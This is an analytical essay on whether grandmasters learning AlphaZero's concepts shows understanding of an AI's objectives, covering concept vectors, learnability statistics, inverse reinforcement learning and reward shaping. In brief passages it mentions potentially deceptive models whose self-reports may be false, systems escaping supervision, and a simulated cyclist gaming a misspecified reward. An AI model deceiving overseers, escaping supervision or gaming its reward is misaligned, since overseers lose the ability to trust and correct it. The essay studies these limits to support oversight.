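# Whether Expert Learnability Is a Valid Test of Understanding an AI's Objectives

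## What the learnability test is and what it is asked to prove

A learnability test checks whether people can acquire a concept that a machine uses. An experimenter teaches experts the concept from examples, tests them on new cases, and compares their answers with those they gave before the lesson. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on four chess grandmasters, using concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. All four found more of the program's moves afterwards. This kind of result is useful to chess players, and it may also bear on the oversight of AI. If experts can learn the concepts behind a system's choices, then perhaps they have understood its objectives, and an overseer (the person or group responsible for approving, correcting or stopping the system) could rely on their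 judgement of it. Showing that the grandmasters learned something does not settle whether that inference holds.

In one position from the study, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3 at move nine, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero preferred to put the bishop on g5. If Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is now on h6. With the pawn there, the black king is exposed. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

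Suppose a grandmaster studies this position and others like it, and afterwards finds moves of the same kind in positions she has never seen. She has learned something from the machine, but does she now know its objectives?

### AlphaZero, its concepts and its goals

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by self-play. It started with the rules and no human games, played against itself, and adjusted its neural network based on the results. To choose a move, it also uses tree search. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, uses the network to guide which branches it follows and to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and plays the move that comes out best.

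A machine concept is a property that the system computes and uses. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", by which they mean that it helps with a task and carries nothing irrelevant. They represent each one as a vector, a direction in the space of the network's internal activations (the numbers that its units take on as it processes a position). To find such a vector *v*, they compare the line of play that the search chose with a line that it rejected, and require that

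*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen and the rejected line. In words, the concept must be at least as present along the plan that AlphaZero prefers as along the alternative. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. A position whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the inequalities for *v* is a prototype of the concept, and the prototypes served as the grandmasters' puzzles. The method assumes that the network encodes its concepts as straight directions. The researchers grant that this is a strong assumption and that they may miss concepts of another form.

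Concepts are easily confused with goals, and "goal" can mean several things. The training objective is the quantity that training rewards, which for AlphaZero is the result of the game. The internal objective is what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. The two may differ, because a system rewarded for winning could come to pursue something that only correlated with winning in the games it played. An instrumental goal is something sought because it serves a further goal, like the black pawn on h6.

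Schut and colleagues treat their concepts as instrumental. They say every plan has the same final goal, to get the best result from the game, while intermediate goals, such as capturing a particular piece on good terms or controlling more of the board, depend on the position. The grandmaster who learns to provoke the pawn has therefore learned a means to that final goal. She already took for granted that AlphaZero plays to win, and nothing in the puzzles put that in doubt. So the study could not have revealed an unfamiliar final goal.

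### Four senses of understanding a concept

People who say that someone "understands" a machine's concept may mean that she can use it to do a task, that she can predict the system's verdicts on new cases, or that she can explain those verdicts. They may also mean that she represents the same thing the system does, so that her judgement and the machine's depend on the same property of the case.

These abilities often occur together, but a person can have one without the others. Suppose a fruit merchant has a machine that picks out pears likely to keep through the winter by accepting those that are heavy for their size. After a season of watching the machine, the merchant's buyer can choose pears that keep just as well, but she goes by the firmness of the neck and can't tell you whether the machine would accept a given pear. A clerk has noticed that nearly all the accepted pears come from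 the shaded side of the orchard, and he correctly predicts whether the machine will accept a pear nineteen times in twenty without knowing the reason. The engineer who installed the machine can explain exactly what it measures but is very bad at judging an actual pear. A farmhand puts the pears in brine and keeps the ones that sink, so he sorts by density, as the machine does, though he has never heard the word and couldn't explain the method. When pears arrive from an orchard where shade is unrelated to density, the clerk's predictions fail, while the farmhand still agrees with the machine.

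Until that load arrives, the clerk and the farmhand are hard to tell apart. Finding out which of them has grasped the machine's concept requires a separating case, a situation in which that concept and the candidate substitute lead to different answers.

The AlphaZero study mainly measured performance. The experimenters gave the grandmasters positions to solve and counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. The score therefore also measures how well the players anticipate AlphaZero's moves. The players did not have to judge how strongly a position displayed a given concept, and they never saw a label for one. They did write down their thoughts, and some of their remarks on particular plans are perceptive. But even the researchers explain the concepts themselves only thinly. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as the use of tactical motifs against an opponent's weaknesses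 for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit a great deal of good chess. They concede that the common element in its puzzles may not be immediately clear.

### Teaching as proof of understanding

The idea of judging a machine's knowledge by what people can learn from it predates AlphaZero and also began with games. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) listed the usual aims of machine learning, such as more accurate or cheaper information, and added intelligibility to the user. In 1988 Michie turned this into three criteria, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner must also state its hypotheses in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must also teach the hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who studies only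 the data. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as only a weak learner by this standard.

For decades nobody tested the ultra-strong criterion experimentally. Muggleton and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a usable measure of comprehension, and they provide one modelled on the reading tests given to schoolchildren. Participants study a short logic program and then answer questions about it. In one example, *p* holds between two people if *p1* links the first to some third person and that third person to the second, and *p1* links a father or mother to their child. Participants are told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and are asked whether *p* holds between John and Harry. It does, because *p* is the relation of grandparent to grandchild. A reader who recognizes this will answer correctly, but so will one who works through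 the rules without ever thinking of grandparents, so a correct answer doesn't show how the reader thinks of the relation.

In their main experiment, people could not work out a relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had read the definition that a machine had learned. The system used inductive logic programming, a method that produces explicit logical rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the comparison as a difference between two randomly drawn groups:

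*E*ₑₓ = τₑₓ − τₕ.

τₑₓ is the average score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τₕ is the average score of people who studied only the examples. The machine can be called ultra-strong only if τₑₓ is higher than τₕ and suitable statistics support the difference.

The test subtracts the performance of unaided learners because explanations can fail to help people, or can make them do worse. Ai and colleagues taught people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit, then also tested them on two related problems. Some learners read explanations that large language models had written from the learned rules. Language models acting as judges, some of which had also written explanations, rated explanations of this kind above hand-crafted ones, but the people who read them did no better than people who taught themselves. *Beneficial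 and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that, in simple two-person games, machine-learned theories helped learners when the theories fell within a certain "cognitive window" and left them significantly worse off than unaided learners when they did not.

The AlphaZero study falls short of Michie's criterion in two ways. It showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's preferred lines of play but no statement of a hypothesis, and it compared each player's score with that player's earlier score instead of with the scores of a group that studied alone. The missing statement matters more for the question of objectives. Participants who read a logic program see the rule the machine learned, but the grandmasters had to guess AlphaZero's concept from examples. They could therefore learn a rationalised substitute, a concept that makes sense to the learner and passes the test but is not the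 one the system uses.

Michie's criterion has recently returned in discussions of AI systems that do science. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, starts from the common saying that people have understood an idea only if they can teach it. He argues that if an AI system found a new principle and successfully taught it to scientists, there would be good reason to think it had found more than an uninterpretable correlation. He wants controlled studies of whether scientists who learn from the machine can then make predictions or design experiments that they could not have before. He also warns that a language model's fluent account may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, so the explanation has to connect with the evidence or reasoning that produced the result.

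Expert learnability is a good standard for scientific discovery, but it does not carry over neatly to objectives. When a machine teaches a biologist what a gene does, the biologist can check the claim against the gene. King points out that experiments may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to mislead anyone, whereas agents in politics or business may be. An AI's objective is a fact about the AI, so a claim about it can be checked only against the system's behaviour, its internal workings and what it reports about itself.

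### Predicting the machine's concept

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a person's understanding of the AI itself. It proposes that a language model should teach users about its own workings in conversation, adapting to what each user already knows. Scoring the user's predictions would then show whether the teaching had worked.

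Let *x* be an input to the model and *y* its output. The concept is a function *f* that assigns a value *c* to the pair. It may be familiar, such as whether the model would rate *y* a good answer to *x*, or foreign, such as whether a particular neuron fires. After the lesson, the person sees new inputs, possibly with their outputs, and guesses a value *ĉ* for each. Her score is the accuracy of *ĉ* against the true value *f*(*x*, *y*). For example, if she has learned from the model that it rates flowery language highly, she should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. If *f* is taken to be the model's choice of chess move, the AlphaZero study was already a prediction test. Asking a player how strongly a new position displays a given concept would test more directly whether she had learned that concept.

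Kim and colleagues offer prediction as a proxy for the person's mental model of the machine, which they would like to measure but consider impossible to evaluate directly. In the pear example, the clerk and the farmhand both do well on the test until someone brings in fruit from another orchard.

The test also needs a way to look up the true value of *f*. Where none exists, the proposal uses results in a practical task instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. This is a serious gap for an internal objective, because an experimenter can look up whether a neuron fired or which move the program played, but has no agreed procedure for looking up what the system is pursuing. Scoring people against the system's stated preferences (what it says it would choose or value) would test whether they understood its statements, which might be false. Kim and colleagues consider their conversational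 method less suitable for high-stakes safety work with potentially deceptive models, and think that directly inspecting a model's internals may work better there.

### The argument from learning to objectives

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), who co-authored the AlphaZero study, expresses the hope that learning machine concepts will help with alignment. She compares the problem of understanding these concepts to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that takes time to grow. An outsider has to learn a good deal about Korean culture before the word makes sense. People and machines share much less than two cultures do, and Kim expects a machine's unexpected behaviour to come from concepts that only the machine has. She concludes that people must learn new concepts to communicate with machines about values and prepare for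 harm.

That is an argument that learning helps, not that passing a test certifies knowledge of an objective. Schut and colleagues do not claim that a test certifies this either. They claim that human experts learned from AlphaZero, and they call the experiment with the grandmasters a proof of concept because the sample was so small. The stronger inference takes several more steps. None of these authors sets it out in full, but a reconstruction would be as follows.

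1. Experts improve on unseen cases because they have learned a concept from the examples.
2. The concept they have learned is the one the system uses.
3. That concept is the system's objective, or reveals it.
4. The experts' understanding holds in the situations that an overseer cares about.

If all four claims are true, experts who pass the test understand what the system is pursuing, and do so where it counts. People who find the argument attractive may also accept a converse:

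5. If no expert can learn an objective, then nobody has understood it.

A rise in scores is not enough to establish claim 1. Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this strong are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. Claim 2 requires evidence linking the player's concept to the machine's. The puzzles for each concept all satisfy the inequalities for a single vector, which is evidence that they have something in common in AlphaZero's representation. But they may also share other features, and the player could have learned one of those instead.

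Claim 3 infers a system's ends from its means, but the means usually don't determine the end. A chess program with the objective of winning would provoke the pawn to h6, and so might one with the objective of making spectacular queen sacrifices. Nobody worries about the second possibility with AlphaZero, because everyone knows DeepMind trained it to win. When a system's internal objective is in doubt, we don't know which further end its familiar means serve.

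As for claim 4, the experimenters divided each concept's puzzles at random between the baseline and the final test, so the players saw new positions of a kind they had already studied. An overseer worries most about situations unlike earlier ones, such as when a system has acquired new powers or escaped its usual supervision. A player's success on similar puzzles is weak evidence about those situations.

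Claim 5, the converse, is logically independent of claims 1 to 4. Those claims would make passing the test sufficient for understanding, while claim 5 makes the possibility of learning necessary for it. Claim 5 is also hard to apply, because an overseer observes only that certain experts failed to learn from certain lessons, and the lessons may be at fault. The players in Ai's games who did worse after instruction had received an explanation poorly suited to them, so their failure does not show that the strategy was beyond them. Whether claim 5 is plausible also depends largely on what is meant by understanding. The engineer with the pear machine never learned to sort pears, yet it would be odd to say that he did not know what the machine was selecting for.

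## Learnability: what four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The argument from learning to objectives begins with claim 1, that experts improve on unseen cases because they have learned a concept from the examples. For this to be true of the grandmasters, they must have improved, and learning a concept must be the reason. The second condition is harder to check, and it depends a good deal on how Schut and colleagues chose the examples, because that choice affects what else the players could have learned from them.

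### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, so the disagreements were likely to involve things the program learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces one preferred line of play and many lower-ranked ones. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. For the remaining pairs, they looked for a vector *v* that scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step.

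Many vectors meet that condition, and the researchers want the sparsest, the one with as few non-zero entries as possible. They approximate this by solving

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*.

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Making it small tends to push most entries to zero, which is how the method enforces the requirement that a concept carry nothing irrelevant. *T* is the length of the preferred line, and *j* is the step at which an inferior line branches off from it. The preferred line therefore has to beat alternatives to its first move, its second move and so on up to *T̃*, which the researchers generally set five steps before the end. (Written exactly like this, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. A solver needs some further condition, such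 as a minimum margin between the two sides.)

In a hypothetical network with three units, the activations on the preferred line might exceed those on an inferior line by 2, 0 and 1 at the first step. A vector that used only the first unit would score the preferred line higher, and so would one that used only the third. If the differences at the next step were 2, −3 and −1, the vector that used only the third unit would be ruled out. Each comparison eliminates candidates in this way, and Schut and colleagues use several inferior lines to make it less likely that *v* reflects noise or combines several ideas. But one of the layers they searched has 16,384 units. In a space that size, the comparisons from a single search tree leave a huge number of possible vectors, so the result depends heavily on the preference for sparsity. If AlphaZero spreads an idea over many units, the sparsest vector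 may capture only part of it.

### Two filters

Many of the vectors this procedure produces would be no use in a lesson, because some represent ideas every strong player knows and others fit only a single position. The researchers therefore filtered them, first for teachability and then for novelty.

To test teachability, the researchers used an AlphaZero checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, as the student. They took the latest checkpoint that chose the same top move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's prototypes. Such a student can already play chess but has apparently not yet learned the concept. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

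The lesson consisted of training the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes. For a position *x*, let π_t(*x*) be the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible moves and π_s(*x*) those that the student assigns. Training reduces

loss = Σ KL(π_t(*x*), π_s(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes that the student had not trained on.

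A student might do better on this test simply because AlphaZero is the stronger player and any of its games would be instructive. So the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did better on its unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions, which is good evidence that the prototypes share something a learner can pick up. But the prototype-trained students also did better on random positions. For a network at least, the prototypes seem to be rich examples of AlphaZero's play in general, as well as of one concept. If they work the same way on people, a grandmaster's score could rise even if she hadn't learned the concept.

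The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. For each set of games, the researchers extracted a list of basis vectors, directions from which one can rebuild other vectors by adding them in suitable amounts. They then tried to rebuild the concept from the first *k* directions of each list. The novelty score is

min_β ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²,

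where *u*ᵢʰ are the directions from human games, *u*ᵢᵃ those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ the amounts of each. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions come closer to the concept. It is a bit like trying to match a colour with *k* tubes of paint from each of two boxes. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's box gave the better match for every *k* they tried.

This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand original vectors. Nobody tested the rejected concepts on people, so their rejection is weak evidence about what people can learn.

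Independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack. In layer 19 of the network, the representations of AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, the figures are 6,771 and 6,544. But this comparison and the novelty score both depend on how AlphaZero's network represents human games. A grandmaster could already know an idea that rarely appears in those games or that the network represents poorly. The grandmasters solved few of the puzzles before the lesson, which is better evidence that the ideas were new to them.

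### The lesson and the scores

All four grandmasters hold or have held a world championship title. In phase 1, each player tried to solve four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. Phase 3 tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave each player different concepts, thirteen in all, because they could not tell beforehand which ones people could learn. The players had a fixed amount of time to learn, and the researchers think unlimited time might have produced deeper insights.

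Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together. A player with three concepts saw twelve positions and had to work out both which positions shared an idea and what that idea was. This is harder than usual chess training, in which a coach sets puzzles on an announced theme.

| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
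| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

The totals and changes in the table are recalculated from the published scores. For player 4, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 but not the 7 out of 15 in the same row. Of the thirteen concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The researchers conclude that humans could learn most of the concepts, but this conclusion covers only the small fraction of concepts that a network had already learned.

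The puzzle with the bishop on g5 illustrates what a player had to find. Every player knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, but it was hard to see how. White's bishop provokes Black's pawn to h6 and retreats to e3, and Black castles. White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and the white queen takes that pawn. Black's knight then jumps to g4, opening a line from a black bishop to the queen. Instead of saving the queen, AlphaZero takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. No quick checkmate justifies this. White continues developing pieces and slowly gains an advantage from the weakness around Black's king.

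In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. It does this partly to prepare to push a pawn to b4 later and let Black take it, even though White's king stands behind that pawn on b1. Players learn early to avoid moving the pawns in front of their king. The grandmaster missed the idea in both positions, but wrote a perceptive note on the queen move after seeing AlphaZero's line and called the pawn push "not natural".

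After the lesson, this player's score on the concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Schut and colleagues cite the improvement as evidence that the concept is learnable, but it is very little evidence on its own. Suppose the lesson had no effect and the player could solve only two of the eight puzzles, whichever test they appeared in. Because the puzzles were divided between the two tests at random, both of those would land in the second test about 21% of the time. The evidence for learning therefore has to come from the thirteen concepts together.

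### How much the scores can bear

Schut and colleagues report that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, with a standard error of 0.12, a difference they call statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much this average would vary if one repeated the study with other, similar concepts. An average seven standard errors above zero would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

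The published counts do not seem to permit a standard error that small. Each concept's gain is a whole number of puzzles. Eight gains are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and together they must come to 11, the difference between 24 and 13. Gains that meet these conditions vary least when five concepts rise by two puzzles, three rise by one and two fall by one. Their squares then add up to 25, so the standard deviation is

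√[(25 − 11²/13) / 12] ≈ 1.14,

and dividing by √13 gives a standard error of about 0.32. Any other set of gains that fits the counts would give a larger one. The researchers may have calculated 0.12 in some other way, or for some other quantity, but they don't give the calculation alongside the figure. They also withhold the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't repeat it.

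With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is still about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is respectable for a small study, but it is the most favourable value the counts allow. A sign test is cruder because it ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, but three or four of them were tested on each player. Player 1 also accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. The other three players together went from 13 out of 40 (about 33%) to 19 out of 39 (about 49%).

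The players probably found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson, though it is hard to say how many more they would find in a larger trial. The study provides much less evidence about why they improved.

The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions. The rise in the grandmasters' scores therefore has several possible explanations. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, since random draws of four puzzles per concept can easily differ in difficulty. Practice on the first set may also have helped by itself.

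Priming, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge, is a more serious possibility. They reply that players this strong look for counterintuitive moves anyway, which is fair but doesn't rule priming out. Every concept came from positions on which a stronger and a weaker AlphaZero disagreed, and the prototypes the researchers describe depend on moves most players would reject. In one, White is attacking Black's king with the queen and rooks, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. A grandmaster already knows that a strange move might be best, but studying AlphaZero's answers gives her a much better idea of how often to expect one in these puzzles. In phase 3 she could therefore distrust her first choice more often, and score higher, without having learned any of the thirteen concepts.

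A study could test this without a second group of world champions. Before and after the lesson, each player could take puzzles for a concept it covers and puzzles for a concept it doesn't. Priming should raise both scores, whereas learning a concept should mainly raise the score on that concept. If half the players took the later puzzles first, differences in difficulty between the earlier and later puzzles would also tend to cancel out.

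Another problem is that the study marked the players' answers against AlphaZero's choices, which may not be the best choices for a human. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people play competitively and exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. A queen sacrifice that works only after many precise moves may be a poor choice for someone who can't calculate them all at the board. The study did not test whether the lesson improved the players' tournament results.

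Schut and colleagues say that statistical conclusions would need a larger experiment. There seems to be no published replication with human players. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines another chess network, which plays without explicit search, and points out that the AlphaZero analysis covered only standard chess positions. The newer network has a rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Grandmasters could be tested in Chess960 too. A player who had learned how to provoke a useful weakness should be able to do it from an unfamiliar start, while one who had learned patterns typical of certain openings might not.

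### What other players have learned from engines

There is much more evidence on whether people learn from superhuman play at all. The clearest comes from Go, where superhuman programs arrived suddenly. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and comparable programs became publicly available the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and found that it rose significantly after such programs appeared.

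The players' improvement is hard to explain by rote copying of the machines alone. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of such a program, and raises the hypothesis that people copy AI solutions and keep them in circulation. To check whether memorised moves could explain the improvement, Shin and colleagues excluded every human move that matched the program's best one. The quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply. The players seem to have learned something that also improved their decisions when they did not choose the program's move.

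Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and this was associated with the rise in quality. But Shin and colleagues say only that superhuman AI "may have improved" human decisions, and they leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. A comparison across years cannot by itself rule out other changes in professional training as the cause.

Comparing players with and without access to the programs provides a better test. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a natural experiment on Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use the new software. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life may have held them back in other ways, but the comparison is still closer to a controlled one than anything in the grandmaster study. The paper also describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found little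 change in the quality of Go moves until a free engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a total gain of about two points. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

The record for chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that quality mostly rose steadily over four decades. Recent neural-network engines had made no significant difference to the best players by 2021, when the data ended. Yet in 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, credited AlphaZero with making him "a very different player in terms of style". Both can be true, because a player can change style without making better moves on average. There are also reasons not to expect a jump like the one in Go. Top chess players were already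 unable to beat the best engines in the early 2000s, so they had been studying with such programs for well over a decade when AlphaZero arrived. They also had little room to improve, and the data cover only a few years of the new engines.

Like the grandmaster study, these studies use a program to grade human play. At least in Go, winners play closer to the program's standard on average, which is some evidence that this is reasonable. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) measured how far each move fell short of that standard, for nearly 500,000 moves by winners of Go matches and a similar number by losers. The average gap was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but a single move is probably weak evidence of who wins.

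The Go players also had years to learn and could put any position they liked to the program. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that such programs have become ubiquitous in serious study, for teaching and reviewing games. The grandmasters, by contrast, had limited time with a fixed set of answers and could not ask why AlphaZero rejected their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest adding that kind of exchange in future work. The Go results make it more believable that experts can learn from a superhuman system, but they don't identify any particular concept that the players learned.

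### How much of claim 1 survives

Claim 1 is probably true if it is read loosely. The scores rose by more than chance can easily explain, and the Go record makes it plausible that studying AlphaZero's play contributed. But on this reading, "a concept" can be anything the players took from the examples, including the rule that AlphaZero's answer is rarely the natural move.

The argument about objectives needs more than a general distrust of natural moves, because claim 2 is that the concept the experts learned is the one the system uses, and that distrust is not one of the thirteen vectors. Claim 1 supports claim 2 only if a player learned the idea that one vector's prototypes share. The best evidence for this comes from the student networks, where the researchers could compare prototypes with random positions, and even there some of the benefit was general. It remains a reasonable guess that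 the grandmasters learned such an idea.

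## Objective: how far an agent's choices reveal what it pursues

Claim 3 was that the concept the experts have learned is the system's objective, or reveals it. The study by Schut and colleagues could not test this, because the grandmasters already knew that AlphaZero plays to win and learned only new ways to do so.

The same success would tell us much less if we didn't know the agent's objective. For example, the makers of a chess program might not say whether they trained it to win or only to avoid losing, in which case a draw would be as good as a win. With either objective, the program would guard its king, fight for the centre and weaken the opponent's pawns when it could. A grandmaster might study a hundred of its moves, predict most of the next hundred, and still not know which objective it had. To find out, she would need to see what it did in something like a level position where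 it could play for a win only by risking defeat.

### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with methods for inferring what an agent pursues, represented as a reward, from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

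In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards would make an observed policy optimal. In the simplest case, they assumed finitely many states and actions, an agent that always takes a best action, an observer who knows the whole policy, and a reward that depends only on the state. Even then, many rewards fit, including any reward that is the same in every state, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. That gives a usable answer, but no particular reason to think the agent has that reward.

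*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that two rewards that lead to the same policy in the same environment also produce data with the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart. More such data or a better algorithm would not remove the difficulty.

### A reward that makes finishing look bad

Two such rewards can look very different. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′ the amount

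*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Their theorem is that every policy that was optimal before the change is optimal after it, and vice versa.

Consider a chain of three states, *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂. At *s*₀ and *s*₁ the agent can step forward or wait, and the task ends at *s*₂. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering *s*₂ and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let the potentials be 0, 5 and 0. The shaped rewards for the two forward steps are

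*s*₀ → *s*₁: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

*s*₁ → *s*₂: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4.

The original return from *s*₀, the discounted sum of rewards, is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The shaped return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9.

If this agent reported its shaped rewards, it would seem to like setting out and dislike finishing, but it would still finish as promptly as before. Waiting at *s*₁ now earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step. Waiting there forever gives a discounted total of −5, which is worse than the −4 for finishing.

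The theorem works because the potentials cancel. The agent receives a bonus for entering *s*₁ and pays it back, with the discount taken into account, when it leaves. What remains is a shift that depends only on where the agent is now. If *V* is the best return available from a state under the original reward and *V*′ the best under the shaped one, then

*V*′(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*),

which gives 0.9 at *s*₀ and 1 − 5 = −4 at *s*₁. Every option in a given state moves up or down by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

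Most changes to a reward are not so harmless. In a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only safe changes are adding a potential-based bonus and rescaling the reward by a positive number.

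Watching the agent learn may not help an observer either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with different estimates of how good its actions are. If those initial estimates are set using the potential function that defines the shaping rewards, both learners make the same updates throughout training. Under a broad class of policies, their behaviour is also indistinguishable.

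### What a change of circumstances can reveal

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed three standard models of how an agent acts on its reward. In two of them, the agent chooses somewhat at random but favours better actions. If the model is correct and the observer has enough data, all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, so the observer can use any of them in the original environment. In the third model, the agent always acts optimally, and its behaviour shows which policies it ranks first but usually not how it ranks the rest. That missing ranking matters to an overseer who blocks the agent's preferred plan and wants to know what it would do instead.

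The guarantee for the first two models no longer holds when circumstances change. If the rewards in the chain stay the same but the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.85, the agent cares a little less about the future, and the returns from *s*₁ are as follows.

| Choice at *s*₁ | Original reward, γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | Original reward, γ = 0.85 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
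| Finish at once | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | −4.1 | 0.85 | −3.9 |
| Wait forever | 0 | −5 | 0 | −3.33 |

An agent with the original reward still finishes, but one with the shaped reward now steps to *s*₁, takes the 4.5 and stays there for good. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a reward inferred under one discount factor may fail under another, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next. They show that, however small the change in discount factor, some pairs of rewards that fitted the old behaviour are as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

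They prove the same for changes in how the environment responds to actions. Suppose pressing a button has always started a pump. We can't infer from the agent's behaviour what reward it attaches to flooding the cellar by pressing the button, because pressing it has never done that. If someone rewires the button so that it floods the cellar, what the agent does could depend on this unknown reward.

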